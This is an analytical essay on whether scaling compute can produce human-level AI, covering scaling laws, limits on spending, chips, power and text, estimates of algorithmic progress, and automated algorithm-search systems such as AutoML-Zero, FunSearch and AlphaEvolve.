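Premise 2 is about finding an intelligent program, and a low loss only means that the program predicts text well, but the two are connected. Kaplan and colleagues found that as networks' loss fell on the kind of text they were trained on, it fell roughly in parallel on books and encyclopedia articles, so what they learned carried over to other text. Chinchilla's prediction error on general web text was only 3.5 per cent lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on a large collection of exam questions.

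A forecaster cannot predict from the average loss which abilities will appear. Suppose only one token in a million depends on multiplying large numbers correctly. A model that learns to multiply might raise its probability for those tokens from 0.001 to 0.99. Its loss on each of them falls by 6.9, but its average loss falls by only 0.000007, which is too little to notice. A model with a better average can also do worse on some subjects. In the comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues, an older and generally weaker model called Jurassic-1 predicted mathematical text better than Chinchilla did.

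Steady progress on small steps can also look sudden to a forecaster who counts only completed long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a hundred-step task about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

Developers therefore have to measure abilities directly, on benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note cases where simple ones fail. Models also quickly reach the top of a benchmark, which then can't measure further progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a newer technique, benchmark stitching, which combines many tests into one scale by comparing models tested on several of them. Such a scale can show whether progress is speeding up, but no score on it is defined as HLMI,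 and it covers only the abilities its tests measure.

### Trial and reward, and longer answers

Since about 2024, developers have put much more effort into two uses of compute besides training models to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes the successful ones more likely. Test-time compute lets the finished model reason at length before it answers. Developers can use these methods to improve a system without a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

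Reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned from text. The networks in the 2020 experiments chose among 50,257 tokens. An untrained network would have about a one in 10²³⁵ chance of guessing a particular 50-token answer. As with enumeration, there are too many possibilities to try, so in practice the network would never earn a reward and would have nothing to learn from. A model that has learned from human text may succeed once in a hundred attempts, which is enough to start improving. In his interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel defends language models on these grounds, calling what they learn from text a good starting point for learning from experience.

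Using extra compute for longer or repeated attempts helps when a model already has some ability to solve a problem, but does little when that ability is almost absent. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts and a program can check the answers, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of success and 300 give 95 per cent. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, 300 attempts give a 0.03 per cent chance.

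Long reasoning can still be worth the compute. Running a network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so Chinchilla would need 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Training it took as much compute as writing 420 million such answers. But a developer pays for training once and for reasoning with every answer, so long answers are most worthwhile for a few valuable problems.

Results on METR's tests and the mathematics benchmarks improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters had expected, and larger training runs were only one of several causes. This is strong evidence that language models had not reached their limit, but much weaker evidence that predicting ever more text would have been enough, because developers had changed the method. Most of the problems in these tests also have answers that a program can check, the kind of problem on which reinforcement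 learning and repeated attempts work best.

### The case against scaling language models

Sutton is now a prominent critic of the approach that others use his essay to justify. He told Patel in 2025 that language models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as earlier systems built on human knowledge were overtaken. He also argues that predicting text gives a model no goal, so it has no way to tell which action is right.

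Patel replied that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training with such a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system only has to work out the consequences of known rules, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. This distinction still mostly holds after the achievements of 2026. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system that rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, and one that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Both systems had a reliable test of success, because a computer can run the rewritten program or try out a flaw.

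These results are harder to reconcile with a stronger claim Sutton made in June 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*, he said generative AI is incapable of real discovery because the models only imitate their training data and cannot evaluate their own outputs. But a model does not have to evaluate its own output if a separate program can, and nobody had previously reported those security flaws, so the model had no reports of them to imitate.

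His more durable objection is that a language model doesn't learn while people use it. Its parameters stay fixed, so what it works out one day is gone the next unless someone puts it back into the text the model reads. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his business partner Javed explains that developers can't just keep training on each new example, because the changes damage what the network has already learned. Some companies avoid this by pooling data from thousands of users and updating the model in batches, but that doesn't help one user who wants to teach it something specific.

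Sutton believes the damage can be fixed. He would give every parameter its own rate of change, so that most of them barely move when the network learns something new. He would also keep adding units with random settings and use training to find the useful ones, since gradients alone are "a very slow process". He and Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026 to build such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Sutton admitted in his MIT lecture that he has no large-scale example.

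Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that uses methods other than language models. The Indian Express describes him and Sutton as part of a group who think that the scaling laws have broken and that more chips will no longer improve the answers. The benchmark results contradict this if it means that systems have stopped improving. But it could well be true that a larger network trained on more text now gains much less than it used to, and the shift to other uses of compute would then be expected.

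Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing company, holds a milder version of this view. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do. At fourfold annual growth, that increase takes a little over three years, so his prediction can be checked around 2029. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a hundred times the compute would remove a bit more than half of the removable error, which could happen whether he is right or wrong.

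Each of these critics thinks human-level AI needs an idea that larger training runs will not supply. If they are right, premise 2 is false for the current method.

### What could slow the growth of compute

Premise 3 is that enough compute will be available within about thirty years. The fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs comes from better hardware and higher spending. According to Genewein and colleagues, the 1.5-fold annual gain from hardware has lasted for six decades, while spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year for only the last decade. Growth in spending also has an obvious limit.

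If the largest training run now costs $1 billion and that cost grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 1 per cent of the world's annual output of about $120 trillion in under eight years and exceed all of it in about thirteen. Growth in spending will have to slow long before then unless AI makes the economy grow at an unprecedented rate. A forecaster cannot assume that it will, because the forecast is about whether such AI will arrive.

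Limits on chips and electricity point to a similar date. If a current chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice and draws 1,000 watts, including cooling, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 116,000 chips for a hundred days, and 116 megawatts of power. If runs grow fourfold a year while each chip becomes 1.5 times as fast without drawing more power, a run ten years later would need two billion chips and about 60 per cent of the electricity the world generates today. Extending the run to a whole year would cut both numbers by a factor of 3.7, but a developer can do that only once, and the gain is smaller than one year's fourfold growth.

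Fourfold growth could nevertheless last for several years. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited mainly by power and chip supply. At the recent growth rate, training runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP that year. Genewein and colleagues also think the trend may continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, citing investment in power stations and very large data centres. They add that progress with current methods could equally reach its natural limits by then.

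Text may run short sooner than electricity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 37 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP needs nearly 600 trillion. Developers can reuse text to some extent, and Hoffmann and colleagues went through Wikipedia more than three times to train Chinchilla. But they caution that their results assume each text appears only once, so the formula may overestimate performance when developers repeat a lot of text.

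Computers can also generate training data. Genewein and colleagues expect that models could get past a shortage of text fairly smoothly by practising in simulations and in the real world. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang objects that several makers of self-driving cars trained them mostly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. Both have a point. Compute can produce unlimited practice in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark the answers. The self-driving example suggests that premise 4 is most at risk for skills such as running a business or caring for patients, where someone has to collect the experience or build a faithful simulator, and much of that work takes real time.

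### Thirty years at different rates

Growth rates that all sound reasonable lead to very different amounts of compute when extended for thirty years. The table starts from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and counts only physical compute, not gains from better methods. Its last column applies the corrected Chinchilla formula far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

| Annual growth | Increase over 30 years | Largest run in 2056, in FLOP | Halvings of the removable error |
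|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold throughout | 10¹⁸ times | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 11 |
| 4-fold until 2030, then 1.4-fold | 1.6 million times | 6 × 10³² | 3 to 4 |
| 1.5-fold throughout | 190,000 times | 8 × 10³¹ | 3 |
| 1.4-fold throughout | 24,000 times | 10³¹ | 2 to 3 |

At the fast rate, developers would have more compute than Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. Growth would slow to roughly 1.4-fold a year if spending stopped growing and hardware improved slightly more slowly than it has. At that rate, developers would gain a little over four orders of magnitude in thirty years, which would just reach the median of her short-horizon anchor and fall well short of her combined estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP.

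The fast rate cannot credibly continue for thirty years. At 20 tokens per parameter, the last training run would need about 4 × 10²² tokens. If all eight billion people each spoke 15,000 words a day, recording that many tokens would take more than 600,000 years. The slow rate would need only about five weeks of such recording, though no such recording exists.

Premise 3 is therefore safe only if human-level AI needs no more than about 10³² or 10³³ FLOP. If it needs much more, the forecast requires either decades of growth that the world's money and electricity could not support, or methods that do far more with each FLOP.

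## How much progress came from better algorithms

Hardware and spending alone do not explain AI's progress. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a language model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the newer model scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. OpenAI must therefore have got more out of each FLOP.

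Other kinds of software have a similar history. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with programs that solve logical puzzles. Three computer scientists ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so better algorithms had helped about as much as better machines.

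### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If one method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and a later one needs 10¹⁹, the gain is tenfold.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded when each one became as accurate as AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs from the ImageNet collection. AlexNet had gone through the training photographs 90 times. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed only four passes and about half as many FLOP per photograph, which together account for a 44-fold saving in computation. Cotra derived her low estimate of algorithmic progress from this figure. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

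The result depends on the starting point and the task. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through its training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the reduction in computing would have been 30-fold. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in only three years.

Ho and colleagues collected published or newly measured errors on the same standard texts for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and each token became more effective by a fixed percentage every year. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year.

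From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while the physical compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold. Physical compute therefore accounted for six of the roughly ten orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also directly estimated what reduced the models' error, and attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger networks and more text. But they caution that no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold.

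### Why newer estimates are higher

Two estimates from late 2025 are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied benchmark stitching to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark rises with the model's ability along an S-shaped curve, and is 50 per cent when that ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI gives their main estimate of algorithmic progress as 6-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and lists two alternative methods that give about 10-fold and 20-fold.

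The other estimate, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used compute most efficiently.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Models from | Gain per year | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy on photographs | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 13 |
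| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error on standard texts | 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across 38 benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6 | 4 |
| MIRI | An existing level of capability | 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

Part of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI also includes later training, such as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. But these models also use more compute for every answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

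MIRI measures how fast developers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached, which they can often do by copying. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. The apparent 33-fold gain omits the compute used to train BERT. The developers of the first HLMI will have no such model to copy, so MIRI's rate is probably too fast for forecasting when it will arrive.

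Hernandez and Brown give a reason to think the measured rates are too slow for that purpose, which is that much of the saving in compute may come before anyone reaches a new level of performance. They guess that enlarging an early program for Atari video games until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken a thousand or more times the compute AlphaGo used. Nobody ran that experiment, so no measurement includes the saving.

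The data are also sparse. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or over 200 million-fold. Epoch AI discards such results, but other trend lines also rest on only a few models. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected that the 2024 method treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date, and Anson Ho, who co-wrote both papers, accepts that this could seriously distort the result. Ho's best guess is now about 10-fold a year, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

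### Which inventions saved the compute

These estimates do not show which inventions were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced individual parts of a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

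No single part made a large difference. A newer method of marking word order gave a 1.44-fold improvement, and a newer rule for updating the parameters gave a 1.67-fold improvement. Different schedules for shrinking the updates over time changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in the computing needed, but they measured only 7.9-fold. Swapping one part at a time makes each improvement look more important than it was. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test raises the total to about 76-fold, still far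 short of 22,000-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives the following savings:

| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
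|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's better balance between network size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88 per cent. If this is right, most of the progress that looked like steady invention came from using two ideas at ever larger scale.

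The exact total is very uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the curves by five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at a point within the experiments, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings for them could also reduce the Transformer's advantage.

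Epoch AI thinks that better training data may explain much of the remaining progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and computer-generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Gains that depend on scale also cannot easily explain why models improved in 2025, when training compute grew little. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. Their study ends in 2023, so they and Epoch AI could both be right about different years.

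### Where hardware ends and algorithms begin

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, nobody can divide the credit for progress neatly between algorithms and compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept the same modern Transformer design but used 4.1 times as much compute each year, the historical trend, the design's efficiency compared with an LSTM would still rise by about 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over a plainer Transformer would stay at twofold, so measured progress against that baseline would be zero.

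Forecasts such as Cotra's treat algorithmic progress as a separate factor that continues even if physical compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms improve AI only if developers have enough training compute to use them. The truth is probably in between. But if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as it might once spending levels off, the 63 per cent in the example would drop to about 12 per cent. A slowdown in hardware and spending would therefore delay HLMI by more than the loss of physical compute alone would.

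At small scales, hardware contributed more than algorithms. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 20, while Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement in hardware.

### The compute that goes into finding algorithms

Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to use them, but there are few figures on how much goes to testing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on compute for research as on compute for training in 2024. This figure covers one company in one year, and the line between research and training is blurred because a disappointing training run also serves as an experiment.

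The usual measurements leave out the compute used to find better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown, for example, counted only each network's final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search, so part of the 44-fold saving depended on compute they did not count.

In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers conclude that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The original Transformer, trained on eight chips in a few days, is a partial exception. Gundlach and colleagues also needed only eight chips and three days of experiments to see that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, but they already knew which two designs to compare.

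Someone with a hundred untested ideas has a harder task, because small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Others may look useless until someone tries them in a large network, so the only sure way to find out whether an idea works is to run the large experiment.

### Can researchers and compute replace each other?

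More researchers might make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments. More compute might also make up for a shortage of researchers, since a laboratory could test ideas it has not thought through. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 1, a firm will use twice as much compute per employee. If σ is near 0, the firm will hardly change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

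Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for the research effort F that comes from compute K and labour L. If both matter equally, it is

F = [½K^r + ½L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Suppose a laboratory starts with K = L = 1, so F = 1, and then gets a hundred times as much labour but no more compute. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
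|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a hundred times as much compute with the same researchers gives the same results as a hundred times as many researchers with the same compute. Premise 2, that compute can replace understanding, requires a high σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When K is the amount of research compute, these data give a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

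But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve. Suppose a laboratory's research compute grows from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP while its main training run grows from 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴. The laboratory has a hundred times as much research compute, but still only enough for a third of a full-sized run. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-sized experiments instead of FLOP, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is about zero, neither more researchers nor more experiments would help much without the other.

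The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, which could badly distort the estimate near zero. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it falls to 0.89, slightly below 1, when the price of compute is calculated differently.

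The formula is also unreliable far from the data. With σ at 2.58, it implies that a laboratory that dismissed all its researchers would keep about a third of its research effort. That is hard to believe for those years, when Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research.

### What insight was worth

Gundlach and colleagues' total suggests that without the past decade's inventions, developers using LSTMs and other older methods would have needed roughly 3,360 times as much compute to match the models of 2023. Compute growing 4.1-fold a year would increase by that much in less than six years. If spending had stayed constant and hardware had improved 1.5-fold a year, it would have taken about twenty years. Over this range, then, more compute could have replaced these inventions, but it would have been expensive.

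The LSTM was the product of decades of research, so this comparison leaves out the progress that led to it. Hernandez and Brown point out that, over a long enough history, algorithmic progress includes the step from brute-force search to methods that can solve a problem at all. They call the gain from that step astronomically larger than any saving researchers have measured since, and no realistic growth in compute would have matched it.

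This history only partly supports premise 2. Researchers had reasons for choosing the tiny fraction of possible designs they tried, but they often could not tell which ideas would work at scale until they had run the experiments. Compute was one input to a search in which people proposed the candidates. Finding out how much human insight such a search needs requires letting machines propose the algorithms.

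## Experiments in automated search for algorithms

In most AI research, people propose methods and computers test them, but in an automated search a computer also proposes the methods. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example that Chalmers published in 1991, long before his philosophical analysis of machine intelligence. He assumed that a neural network should change each parameter by a weighted sum of a few nearby signals, and used a genetic algorithm to choose the weights. His search could find a good formula of that type, but no other kind of learning. People build knowledge into a search by limiting what it can produce and by choosing its starting point and its test of success.

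### Searching for network designs

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the design of a network's layers. A network called the controller generated designs for other networks as lists of choices. For each layer of an image network, it chose the height, width and number of filters (which detect small patterns) and the earlier layers to connect. The system trained a network of each design on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of object, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to accurate networks.

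Each layer's filters had 64 possible settings, so a 15-layer network had about 10²⁷ possible designs even without counting the connections. The controller tried 12,800 designs. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), Zoph and Le used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, which is equivalent to running one processor for 46 to 61 years.

Zoph and Le's best network mislabelled 3.65 per cent of the test photographs. A similar network designed by people mislabelled 3.74 per cent, and another, which used a technique missing from the search, 3.46 per cent. But Zoph and Le had helped the search by grouping the layers into blocks of three, choosing where to put two layers that shrink the image, and adding 40 filters to every layer afterwards. The extra filters alone cut the error from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent. An earlier version without these changes had an error of 5.50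 per cent. Giving the search more freedom, by letting the controller also choose how far each filter moves between readings, raised that to 6.01 per cent.

They also searched for a recurrent cell, the formula that a network such as an LSTM applies at every word. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The best one reduced perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 66.0 to 62.4. A perplexity of 62 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely words. The new cell resembled the LSTM in many ways. A year later, people invented the Transformer, which has no recurrent cell, so this search could not have found it with any number of processors.

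The controller did better than random choice in Zoph and Le's own comparison. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tried a stronger random search that stopped training weak designs early. The network it found had an error of 2.85 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading search method. On text, the two were almost equal. DARTS, a method that uses gradients to choose designs, still did better, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

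Random search was competitive here because people had prepared the search spaces well. It can compete only if a large share of the possible designs are good, and Real and colleagues point out that researchers had built these spaces from sophisticated layers that experts had already designed.

### Starting from school mathematics

Real and colleagues removed most of that help. Their programs use 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. None of the operations calculates a derivative, so the search has to build any gradient formula from simpler steps. Each program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions, and one that runs after the program sees each correct answer. A program's score depends on how accurately it predicts new examples after this training.

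Evolution starts with empty programs. In each cycle, the computer copies the best of about ten programs picked at random, usually makes a random change to the copy, and removes the oldest program.

To find out how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues generated programs at random for linear regression, one of the easiest learning problems. They allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the number of instructions in advance. Even so, only about one program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written one. Evolution found such programs five times as often. For another trivial task, good programs were as rare as one in 10¹², and evolution's advantage grew as the tasks got harder. When the data followed a nonlinear pattern, random search found none.

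Evolution did solve the nonlinear tasks, in which the correct answers came from small neural networks with random parameters. When the test used only one such network, evolution produced a program that contained that network's parameters as constants. This no longer worked with 100 different networks, and evolution then produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation, which calculates gradients by working backwards through the network. Here too, people had allowed only the operations that such a network needs and had fixed the length of each part of the program.

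In the main experiment, Real and colleagues allowed nearly all the operations and let the length vary. The predicting and learning parts could together hold up to 66 instructions, each with 58 possible operations. That makes more than 10¹¹⁶ combinations, not counting the choice of numbers that each instruction works on. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. They report that each core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, so the search could have tested roughly 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹³ programs. This speed depended on very small tests, in which a program had to distinguish two classes of simplified pictures.

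The best evolved program classified full-sized pictures from two classes correctly 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a simple two-layer network designed by people. It used several techniques that researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input and combining the parameters from different stages of training. In a follow-up experiment, evolution produced a schedule that made corrections smaller as training went on in all 30 runs with little training time, but in only 3 of 30 runs with more time, so the schedule was an adaptation to the task and did not arise just by chance.

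The evolved program was still far behind the best human designs. It mislabelled about 16 per cent of pictures when choosing between two classes, while Zoph and Le's network had mislabelled under 4 per cent when choosing among ten. The search space could not represent convolution, and because the programs had no loops, evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. Evolution reached gradient descent without a theory of learning, which supports premise 2 for simple methods, but it has not been shown to work for methods that nobody knows yet.

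### Language models that propose programs

Random changes usually make a program worse. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose changes that are more likely to work. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built FunSearch on this idea:

1. A person writes a program that scores solutions, along with a simple first attempt at solving the problem.
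2. The computer shows the language model two earlier attempts, favouring those with high scores.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The scoring program tests it, and the computer stores it if it is valid.
5. The computer returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares a later version of this loop to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the user's scoring program measuring fitness.

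FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. On a three-by-three grid whose lines wrap around the edges, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions, the search space contains around 10⁷⁶³ possibilities. After the model had written about a million programs, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, the largest found up to then. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used 15 copies of the model and 150 ordinary processors.

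The researchers had also supplied a skeleton program that adds one point at a time and never breaks the rule, so the language model only had to write the function that decides which point to add next. On a related problem, FunSearch improved a known bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. People then noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's program and used it to improve the bound much further.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to programs hundreds of lines long. They applied the system to over 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a faster way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers), which takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and one based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969 takes 49. A computer can easily check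 that such a method is exact and count its multiplications. AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based program for finding these methods and improved it through 15 changes.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubts that this result has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so he calculates that the new method would need between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers. Davis is a computer scientist but stresses that he is not an expert on these problems. He also complains that the team didn't report how much human time, how many attempts or how much compute its results took.

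*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, partly fills this gap. Experts spent many months adjusting their problems as they discovered hidden constraints and learned which scores would lead the system to valid solutions. People were therefore also searching for a test that would make the automated search work.

### Speeding up AI training

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve AI itself. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one part of the training software for Gemini, Google's language model, 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, this part took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

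A saving of 1 per cent is worth a lot of money on a large training run, but it is small compared with ordinary algorithmic progress. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, they gain 1 per cent about every three days. The change made existing calculations faster without altering how the model learns.

### What the language model contributes

| Search | Source of new candidates | Candidates tested | What people supplied, besides the test |
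|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, images | A network trained by reward | 12,800 | Types of layer and a short list of settings |
| Real and colleagues, main experiment | Random changes | Roughly 10¹³ or more | Basic operations and a three-part structure |
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues | A language model | About a million | Usually everything except one function |
| Novikov and colleagues | More capable language models | Thousands | A first version of the program |

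Without its language model, a system like AlphaEvolve would have to rely on random changes, as Real and colleagues did. Their search tested at least a million times as many candidates as FunSearch, but the problems differed too much for the table to show how much of that gap was due to FunSearch's language model.

Comparisons between language models give more direct evidence. FunSearch's results did not depend much on which model it used, provided the model had been trained on enough code, and Novikov and colleagues write that larger models did not help it. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, did better with better models. The difference may be that a short function needs only sensible variations, while a program of several hundred lines needs a model that can account for how its parts fit together.

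Testing fewer candidates does not necessarily take less compute. FunSearch needed tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, so a million of them would take at most about 330,000 hours. AlphaEvolve can test one candidate for around 100 hours, and a little over three thousand such tests would take just as long. The language model makes it practical to search when each test takes a lot of compute.

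The approach does not depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. But every language model in these systems learned from programs that people wrote, so the searches started with a large amount of human knowledge. Their success is little evidence about whether a search that starts with almost none would work.

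### Discovering rules for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is where machines have come closest to replacing a human-designed learning method. An agent needs a rule for changing its parameters after it sees the results of its actions. Most human-designed rules use a value function, which estimates future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes how a computer discovered both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions.

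The method has two levels of learning. Agents learn in a set of environments by following the current learning rule, and an outer training process adjusts the rule so that agents who follow it earn more reward. This process produced an alternative to the value function. The rule was trained only in toy environments, but it also worked on much more complex Atari video games, where its performance was respectable but not outstanding.

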